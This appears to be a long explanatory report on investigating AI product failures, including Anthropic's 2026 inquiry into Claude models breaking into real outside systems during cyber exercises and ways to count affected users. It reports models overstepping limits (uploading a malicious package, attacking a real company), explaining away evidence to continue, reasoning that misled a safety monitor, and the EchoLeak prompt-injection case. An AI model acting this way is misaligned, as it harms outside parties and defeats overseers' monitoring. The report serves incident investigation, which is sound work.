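Ezell and colleagues base their framework on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a human error to the conditions, supervision and organisational decisions behind it. They treat an AI agent's failure as a similar chain of causes. Choices in building the system (system factors) and the circumstances in which someone uses it (contextual factors) lead to a flaw in how the agent handles its task (a cognitive error), and that flaw comes immediately before the harm.

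| Category | What it covers | Possible example at the pharmacy | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The edited prompt no longer contains a safety instruction | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs for each version |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information the agent receives | The database returns its missed-dose advice in an unexpected place | The user's messages, retrieved text, tool versions, tool errors, the tool's state |
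| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | The model overlooks a warning in the drug's entry | The model's written reasoning, its answers and actions |

The model's reasoning, its outputs and the timestamps can also help to test the other two categories.

The four kinds of cognitive error correspond to stages of a task. If the assistant overlooks the warning, it has made an error of observation. If it reads the warning but thinks it applies only to children, it has made an error of understanding. In the third kind, it understands the entry but decides to answer a question that it should have passed to a pharmacist. In the fourth, it settles on the right advice but leaves out the word "not". Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe visible flaws in behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. The labels make the description of a failure more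 precise, but engineers who conclude that the model misread the entry still have to find out why.

The framework produces hypotheses, but there is often too little public information to choose between them. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The scaffolding did not filter out the instructions (a system factor), and Copilot could read the attacker's email (a contextual factor). But Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These errors would need different fixes, and an investigator would need Copilot's logs and reasoning to tell them apart.

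### Restoring one component at a time

The most direct way to test a suspected component is to restore its earlier version, keep everything else fixed and rerun the conversation. The pharmacy's system has three recent changes. Each can be kept or reverted, so there are eight combinations.

Suppose the old system prompt told the assistant to refer patients to a pharmacist whenever the drug's entry did not answer their question. The pharmacy deleted that sentence because it produced too many referrals. Meanwhile, the new database format moved the missed-dose advice into a separate field, which the scaffolding drops. The developer runs each combination 1,000 times and gets these invented results:

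| Model | Prompt | Database format | Bad answers in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 0 |
| New | Old | Old | 0 |
| Old | New | Old | 0 |
| Old | Old | New | 0 |
| New | New | Old | 0 |
| New | Old | New | 0 |
| Old | New | New | 10 |
| New | New | New | 40 |

The failure requires both the new format and the new prompt. With only the new format, the assistant finds no advice in the entry and refers the patient to a pharmacist, and with only the new prompt, the entry still contains the advice. With both, the assistant has neither the advice nor the instruction to refer, so it answers from what the model learned in training and is sometimes wrong. This also happens with the old model version, but the new version makes the bad answer four times as common.

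An investigator who tests only some of the combinations can easily reach the wrong conclusion. Adding each change on its own to the old system produces no failure, which seems to clear all three changes. Restoring only the old prompt in the current system makes the failure disappear, which seems to prove that the pharmacy was at fault. Restoring only the old database format also makes it disappear, which seems to prove that the database supplier was at fault.

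The last two findings are both correct. The failure required both the prompt edit and the new format. Both changes would probably meet the European Commission's draft test for a causal link, although different companies made them. Each company could accurately report that the other's change had caused the failure.

When either of two changes is enough to cause a failure, undoing only one won't stop it. An investigator who tests them one at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. The failure stops only when the investigator undoes both together.

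The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, can be used to divide responsibility in such cases. It considers every order in which the changes could have happened and averages how much each change adds to the failure rate. Of the 4% failure rate in the example, it assigns 1.5 percentage points each to the prompt and the database format and 1 point to the model. This is a reasonable convention for dividing blame, but engineers can't tell from it what to repair.

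The best repair might be to a component that never changed. The scaffolding has always discarded fields it does not recognise, which did no harm until the database supplier added a field containing the missed-dose advice. Correcting the scaffolding would get that advice to the model without undoing any of the three changes. But the scaffolding is the same in all eight rows of the table, so comparing the rows can't show that it contributed to the failure. An engineer would have to discover that by reading the logs.

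At the speeds and prices assumed earlier for repeat runs, 8,000 short chats take about 13 minutes and cost $160, while 8,000 agent runs take 13 days and cost $160,000. Each further change doubles the number of combinations, so ten changes produce 1,024.

### What blocks a substitution test

Assembling the combinations is usually harder than running them. The pharmacy has its old prompt, the database supplier has the old format and the developer has the old model. If the developer has withdrawn that model, the pharmacy and the supplier can test only the four combinations that use the new one. They would still find that the prompt and the format had failed together, but not that the new model had made the failure four times as common. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in couldn't run the model behind most of the attack at all.

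Saved data can replace some missing parts. If the pharmacy kept a few of the database's old responses, an engineer can feed them to the scaffolding without asking the supplier to restore the old format. But a prompt written for one model version may work badly with another, so a system rebuilt from mixed versions may fail in ways the original would not have.

A new model version may differ from the old one in its training data, the feedback it received and the behaviour its developer rewarded. Swapping versions tests all of these changes at once. OpenAI suspected that several harmless-looking training changes had combined to make GPT-4o flattering. No deployer could have tested those changes separately, because they came in a single version. To separate the effects, the developer has to retrain the model without one of the changes and compare the results, a procedure called ablation.

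METR recommended ablations in a July 2026 proposal for investigating why AI agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants investigators to answer two groups of questions. The first is about the behaviour:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
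- Did it try to deceive people, and did different copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

In its second group of questions, METR asks whether the behaviour came from particular runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour), whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause.

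Complete transcripts can answer many of the questions in the first group. Finding out whether an agent would have done something worse requires running the model in new situations, because transcripts only record what happened. METR therefore asks for outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. A developer with 15 days could probably answer most of the questions in the first group, but few of those about training.

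### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

An investigator can apply the same test to the steps of an agent's run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned a failure into a success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

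Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify from the logs which agent caused the failure and at which step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Models were better at naming the agent when shown the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the log one step at a time. Newer models may well do better than the old ones tested here. At these accuracies, though, an automatic diagnosis is useful only for suggesting where a person should start reading.

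The definition also assumes that one step was decisive. This works when an agent copies the wrong number and then uses it in every later calculation. It works less well for the pharmacy, where correcting either of two things would have prevented the bad advice, and poorly for an agent that passes up dozens of chances to stop.

### Anthropic's first account of its break-ins

Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows how the cause attributed to a failure can change as the evidence improves. In July 2026 the company found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an AI system has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. A misconfiguration had connected the exercises to the real internet.

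In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In the third, an internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and its longer alignment assessment (9 September) identify contributing factors in four places.

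| Place | Contribution to the incidents |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Irregular, the company that built the exercises, left internet access open after a misunderstanding with Anthropic; better checks by either company could have caught this |
| Prompt | It told the models that they had no internet access and did not state which systems they could attack |
| Environment | One fictional company shared its name with a real one; in another exercise, the target machine shut down after 24 hours and left the model with nothing legitimate to attack |
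| Model | The models explained away evidence that systems were real, or assumed they had permission, and continued |

In July Anthropic gave most weight to the first three. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). The models had been misinformed about the internet, and in their written reasoning they often described real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. It was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three models, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

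In September Anthropic still believed that the incidents would not have happened without the misconfiguration that left the exercises connected to the internet. But it now also blamed two kinds of misaligned behaviour in the models. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had written.

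### How far a model's explanation counts as evidence

Investigators have good reason to start with a model's written reasoning. It often contains a false assumption or an explicit plan, which can help them choose which of a thousand actions to examine. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. If a developer has trained a model this way, the written reasoning may not reveal a bad plan even if the model had one.

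Mythos 5's written reasoning was misleading in another way. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of actions. The model could therefore recognise real evidence, but it interpreted that evidence differently during the task. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

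Asking the model afterwards did not settle the question. Anthropic cut the transcript at various points, inserted a question and recorded many answers. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, but did so in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When it conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

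Opus 4.7 changed its answers in the opposite direction. In 75% of samples it replied that it had authorisation to access the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model answered every time that it did not. The second question may have prompted a proper check, or it may have signalled which answer the questioner wanted. Either way, the later answer is weak evidence of why the model attacked.

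A model's reasoning can also mislead the AI monitors that developers use to detect incidents. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. But with the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only when the model's reasoning mentioned it. A developer should probably run such a monitor with and without the reasoning and examine the cases where the results differ.

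Anthropic tried to avoid relying on the model's statements by examining its internal activity, partly with a tool that translates the activity into sentences. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, a translation described it as real. The model might have had doubts that it never wrote down, but the tool's translations can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

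The company still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is hard to reconcile with its mistake in July. An experiment that changes one thing and counts the model's actions is better evidence of cause, because it works even if the model's account of itself is wrong.

### Changing the transcript and running it again

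Anthropic's main experiments were substitution tests that replaced part of the transcript. Anthropic cut the transcript at a chosen action, edited what the model had just read, and let the model continue many times. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tools' responses.

In one test, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet connection was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This result is the strongest evidence against the July interpretation, because correcting a mistaken belief should have reduced the attacks if that belief had caused them.

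When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The prompt also mattered, as Anthropic had suspected in July, but the effect of changing it faded too quickly for a simple fix. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came just before its next turn, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The full incident ran to nearly 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the beginning might have had little effect by the end.

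The same kind of experiment gave a different explanation for Opus 4.7. The model already described the company as real in its reasoning, and adding a record of the company's years in business made almost no difference. But when a banner on the company's system stated that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model accessed the system fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those reruns it only read data. A firm note from the operator reduced the share to zero. The model's mistake was about permission, so making the exercise look more or less realistic would not have addressed it.

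The tests also weakened Anthropic's one encouraging finding from July. Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck. Even at a low rate, the model could be likely to stop eventually if it gets many independent chances, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent.

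The environment had contributed to that incident by giving the model no way to end a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic changed the instructions to allow this, the model ended the task in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outside party's machine.

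Finally, Anthropic tested other Claude models by giving them the transcript of Mythos 5's incident up to the decision about PyPI and sampling one more turn. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of samples, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined in all of theirs. So the PyPI upload resembles the pharmacy's failure, in that closing the internet connection would have prevented it and using a different model might have too.

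On the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point. Because a single turn that follows another model's actions is a limited test, Anthropic also built simulated exercises with no legitimate solution and ran each model 150 times from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the software that ran the exercises was designed to provoke misconduct. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than any single rate.

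### Looking for a cause in training

Knowing that Mythos 5 contributed to the failure does not explain why it behaved that way. Anthropic searched the records of its reinforcement learning for mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. A classifier found such reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had been rewarding this reasoning, the rate should have risen.

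A narrower pattern looked more suspicious. In some computer-use tasks with faulty designs, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the websites were fake, and it did so more often than most other recent models. The websites were in fact fake during training. Anthropic suggests that because so many training tasks are simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but no published experiment tests it directly.

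The best evidence about training comes from comparing two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained before release. Training for the first included early forms of tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and the model earned a reward on them only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these tasks out and also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Because the training differed in two ways, the comparison could not show which difference mattered.

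Anthropic later took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. It scored the severity of biased reasoning in 12 test scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained on more of these tasks about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks leaving these tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, though it has found no single root cause.

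Resuming training from a checkpoint takes less computing than retraining from the beginning, so other developers could use it to test a suspected cause. They can't use it to test the effect of anything the model learned before the checkpoint. They also need a checkpoint from the right moment, saved before they knew there would be an incident.

A separate incident supports the September view over the July one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so Irregular's misconfiguration can't explain those runs.

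Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement that came from training should carry over to real use, but one that depended on the models recognising the test might not.

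Anthropic's simulated exercises can't settle this. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic admits that models may be able to recognize its test environments, for example because messages supposedly from people read as if an AI wrote them. A more convincing test would use situations that a model can't distinguish from real work, but Anthropic describes building such tests as an unsolved problem.

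METR is investigating the incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two organisations can extend it.

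## Counting the users and requests affected

Knowing that the new prompt and the new database format together caused the bad advice doesn't tell the pharmacy how many patients received it. "How many people were affected?" can mean three different things:

- exposed people used the system while the fault was present, so they could have encountered it;
- affected people received a faulty output;
- harmed people suffered damage because of that output.

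Everyone who used the assistant in the ten days counts as exposed until investigators know the cause. If the cause was the later of the two changes, and that change came four days into the period, the number of exposed conversations falls from 200,000 to about 120,000. A patient who read the advice to double a dose counts as affected even if she ignored it. She counts as harmed only if she followed it and the extra medicine hurt her. The same incident can therefore include 200,000 exposed conversations and only one harmed patient.

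The count also depends on the unit used. A request is one message sent to the model, a conversation usually contains several requests, and one patient may hold several conversations. With agents, the affected party may not be a user. For example, the 15 outside systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package would not appear in any count of Anthropic's users.

### When the fault leaves a marker

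Counting is easiest when the logs record which server, model version or software build handled each request. An engineer can then use one database query to count the requests that went through the faulty part, without reading any conversations. For the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, InfoQ reports that version 2.1.116 completed the repairs and that the API was never affected. Anthropic could therefore exclude API traffic and narrow the rest by date and version.

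A marker counts exposed requests, but a request can pass through a faulty component and still get a good answer. Repeat runs can help estimate how many exposed requests got bad answers. Suppose 12,500 of the exposed conversations at the pharmacy were about missed doses, and the developer reran one patient's question 1,000 times and got 40 bad answers. A 4% failure rate would mean about 500 affected conversations, and the 95% interval for 40 failures in 1,000 runs would mean about 370 to 675. This assumes that other patients' questions get bad answers as often as the one the developer reran, which is a large assumption because a change of wording can greatly affect the failure rate.

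### From requests to users

A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If requests fail independently, a user's chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ, where *r* is the failure rate and *m* is the number of requests the user makes. If 0.8% of requests fail, the chance is about 30% for a user who makes 45 requests and 55% for one who makes 100. If every user made 45 requests, a developer could truthfully report that the fault affected fewer than 1% of requests even though about 30% of users had experienced it.

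The calculation is inaccurate when failures cluster. Many systems use "sticky" routing, which keeps sending a user to the same server. The table below assumes 10,000 users who make 45 requests each, with 3,600 failed requests in every row.

| How the router assigns servers | Users with at least one failure | Failures per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Afresh for every request | About 3,030 (30%) | 1.2 |
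| Once per session of five requests | About 700 (7%) | 5.2 |
| Once per user | 80 (0.8%) | 45 |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that initially misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and misrouted at least one message for about 30% of Claude Code users. These figures match the first row only by coincidence, because the routing was sticky and the share of misrouted requests later rose to 16% in the worst hour.

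Uneven use also lowers the number of affected users. If half the users make 5 requests and half make 85, the average is still 45, but independent failures affect about 27% of users instead of 30%. A developer whose logs contain user identifiers should count the distinct users among the marked requests instead of using the formula.

### When only the text shows the failure

If the pharmacy doesn't know the cause, or the cause left no marker, the only sign of the failure is what the assistant wrote. Nobody can read 200,000 conversations in a few days, so the developer would probably use a classifier, typically a second language model, to flag suspicious ones. The classifier's accuracy is described by its sensitivity, the share of bad conversations it flags, and its specificity, the share of good conversations it doesn't flag.

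Let θ be the true share of bad conversations. The flagged share combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

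Suppose the pharmacy's classifier flags 1.2% of the 200,000 conversations, or 2,400, and its sensitivity is 80%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the classifier's specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms among the 2,400 flags | Estimated affected conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 2,400 | 0 |
| 99.0% | About 1,995 | About 506 |
| 99.2% | About 1,590 | About 1,010 |

Raising the assumed specificity by 0.2 percentage points doubles the estimate, and lowering it by the same amount reduces the estimate to zero. Most of the flags are false alarms, as with repeat runs of a rare behaviour. If the specificity were below 98.8%, the formula would give a negative number, which would mean that the assumed error rates don't fit these logs.

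Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A Stanford team tested people in Santa Clara County, California, for signs of past infection, and 1.5% tested positive. If the test's specificity had been 98.5%, every positive result could have been false. The team's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7–1.8%. The blog post *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened this to 0.3–2.4%, mainly by allowing the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, warn more generally that estimates for rare diseases can be highly sensitive to uncertainty about the test.

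For common problems, the correction may hardly matter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the packages, and the corrected figure was 26.5%.

The pharmacy could first select the 12,500 conversations about missed doses, where bad advice is more common. At the same error rates, the classifier would raise about 120 false alarms instead of 1,995, and a 0.2-point error in specificity would shift the estimate by about 30 conversations instead of 500. However, the classifier's false alarms may come mostly from missed-dose conversations, because those look most like the failure. Its specificity among them would then be much lower than 99%, and the developer would have to measure it again on that group.

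The same caution applies to any accuracy figure measured elsewhere. The correction still works if failures are more common in the logs than in the test data, but it assumes that the classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate in both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore limits the correction to cases where the test set is representative and large enough. A classifier tested on neat, invented questions could easily have a different specificity on hurried messages from real patients.

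### Sampling error and human review

In practice, the developer has to estimate the classifier's error rates from conversations that people have labelled by hand. Lee and colleagues' margin of error therefore covers both the sampled logs and the labelled set. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

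where *f* is the flagged share, *n* the number of conversations classified, *se* the sensitivity, *sp* the specificity, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of good and bad conversations in the labelled set.

Suppose the pharmacy has labelled 1,000 good conversations and 100 bad ones, and measured a specificity of 99.0%. The 95% margin around the estimate of 506 is about ±1,560, so the true number could be anywhere from none to roughly 2,070. Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for more than 99% of the variance, so running the classifier on more logs or labelling more bad conversations would barely narrow the margin. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labelling effort according to which error rate adds more uncertainty.

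Sampling error is modest by comparison. Classifying a random 20,000 conversations instead of all 200,000 would add a margin of error of about ±380 to the estimate. The margin grows if bad answers cluster among a few patients who ask repeatedly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) draws many comparisons from each of 82 papers and handles the similar clustering problem by resampling whole papers. The pharmacy could likewise resample patients, keeping each patient's conversations together.

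The pharmacy would do better to have pharmacists read all 2,400 flagged conversations, which takes 40 hours at one a minute, than to measure the classifier's specificity more precisely. Every false alarm they reject drops out of the count, so the specificity no longer affects it. Measuring the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 labelled good conversations, or more than 630 hours of reading at the same rate, and would still leave an uncertainty of about ±250 conversations.

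If the specificity really was 99.0%, the pharmacists would confirm about 405 bad answers. To estimate how many the classifier missed, they could also read 3,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random. If they found two more bad answers, that would suggest about 130 missed cases among all 197,600 unflagged conversations, with a 95% interval of 16 to 476. The total would then be about 540, with a range of roughly 420 to 880. All this reading would take 90 hours, or just under four working days for three pharmacists.

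Human labels contain errors too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a model to label 391,000 messages and checked its labels against 560 human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the model and the researchers was 0.57, only slightly below the researchers' agreement with one another, 0.61. Advice to double a dose should be easier to recognise than a delusion, but doubling is occasionally correct for some medicines, and pharmacists might disagree about borderline answers.

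### Failures that the classifier can't see

If the classifier flags nothing, the correction is useless, because the formula gives zero or a negative number however many failures there were. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe such a case at their company, which makes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

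The model that graded the conversations detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, its written comments described suspected bugs in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of them. Engineers had also based the pass-or-fail check only on crashes and a few fixed rules, so the model's scores did not affect the result. An investigator should therefore search a grading model's written comments as well as its verdicts.

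Zhang and colleagues found that the grader was worst at detecting faults spread across several turns. In one scenario, a customer filled a cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then confirmed the order. At the pharmacy, a patient might mention kidney disease at the start and ask about a missed dose six messages later, and an answer that looks fine by itself could be dangerous for her. OpenAI also says that signals of self-harm risk can be subtle or spread across messages. Zhang and colleagues' study is small and covers one product, so its detection rates may not apply elsewhere, but a classifier that checks one answer at a time will have trouble detecting such cases.

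### Rates that developers have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates about what users wrote rather than about model errors, but rare conversations of either kind are hard to count for the same reasons.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
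| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

0.07% of 800 million weekly users would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI gave no margins of error and warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. It acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of rare conversations means accepting some false positives. This is a severe problem at such low rates, because one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary messages would alone produce a flagged share of 0.01%. OpenAI did not publish the classifier's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for them.

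These figures also show how failures, or in this case messages, cluster by user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. If the 0.01% of messages were spread randomly across users, about 0.26% of users would send at least one. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% implies that fewer people sent them, at roughly four each. A developer that used the formula that assumes independence would have overstated the number of users almost fourfold.

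Anthropic has published an estimate with a margin of error. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for how far the assistant might distort the user's beliefs or decisions. The larger model rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. A separate check of conversations with moderate or severe potential found signs of actual distortion, such as the user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of all conversations.

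The 95% interval for the second figure, 0.045–0.052%, reflects only sampling error, so it considerably understates the true uncertainty. In a test, the screening model kept almost 90% of relevant conversations. If it also missed just over 10% of the cases with actual distortion, correcting for this would raise the estimate to about 0.053%, which is above the interval. The larger model's ratings were within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but a moderate case rated as severe counts as agreement by that measure.

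Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a privacy-preserving system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced. Clio has models summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group, so staff can study usage without reading individual chats. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the pharmacy's 200,000 would have cost about $100. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

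An error rate of 6% is acceptable for ranking common uses, but far too high for counting a failure that occurs in 0.25% of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for identifying rare behaviours. Its standard version also deletes groups with too few accounts, to protect privacy. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off that threshold and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. An investigator could use this version to find an unexpected kind of failure, then build a dedicated classifier to count it.

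### Traffic and people missing from the logs

Even a perfect classifier counts only the conversations it is run on. Chatterji and colleagues left out business plans, users who had not logged in, users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of typical use, but after an incident they could remove people the developer needs to count, such as a teenager who received dangerous advice and then deleted the chat.

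Deleted and zero-retention conversations may still appear in billing records, so a developer can sometimes count them as exposed without knowing whether they were affected. Suppose the pharmacy can search 180,000 of its 200,000 conversations and finds 450 bad answers. If the missing 20,000 have the same rate of bad answers, the total is 500. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 450 to 20,450. A report should state the assumption, particularly if people may have deleted conversations because something went wrong.

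Developers need to count traffic through cloud resellers separately. In the 2025 routing fault, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If Anthropic had applied the worst hourly rate from its own platform to Amazon's customers, it would have overstated the peak share there almost ninetyfold.

The number of accounts affected is a poor estimate of the number of people affected. A family may share one login, and one person may have several. If a developer sells through an API, a pharmacy may be a single customer with thousands of patients who do not appear in the developer's account records. Reporting "one customer affected" would then be accurate but badly misleading, and only the pharmacy could count the patients.

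Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A download may go unused or supply a service with a million users. The developer can report the number of downloads, if it knows, but should not present that as the number of users.

The largest gap is harm that happens after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues call their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never come back to say so. Developers can learn more by asking users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI surveyed users inside ChatGPT and linked heavy users' answers to classifier results from their conversations. After an incident, the pharmacy should be more direct and telephone every patient who a pharmacist has confirmed received bad advice. It would learn how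 many took the extra dose and warn anyone still planning to.

### Stating the count

A first count is usually too low, as when Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models in July 2026 and disclosed a fourth in September. A report should give a lower bound of confirmed cases only, a range for the likely total, and the basis for both. The basis should include the dates and systems searched, the share of conversations missing, how many conversations people read, and how they chose them. If the developer can't justify a range, it should write "unknown" instead of repeating the lower bound as if it were the total.

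The pharmacy's figures, assuming that it could search every conversation, might look like this:

| | Lower bound | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 200,000 conversations | Higher if the fault is older than the recent changes | Server logs for the ten days since the earliest change |
| Affected | 407 conversations | About 420 to 880, at 95% confidence | Pharmacists read all 2,400 flagged conversations and confirmed 405, then found 2 more among 3,000 random unflagged ones |
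| Harmed | 1 patient | Unknown | Hospital report; the pharmacy has not yet telephoned the affected patients |

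## How long developers took to explain failures in their products, 2024 to 2026

Developers have published enough dates about nine product failures to show how long diagnosis took. In five, the developer published a cause within about five days of recognising the problem. The other four took from about six weeks to five months or more. One of the nine was a harmless verbal habit, but OpenAI still had to find its cause.

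The dates below come from the developers' own accounts where possible and otherwise from press reports.

| Failure | Fault introduced | First signal | Containment | First public statement | Cause published | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's nonsense | 20 Feb 2024 | 20 Feb | 21 Feb | 20 Feb | 22 Feb | Which GPU configurations failed |
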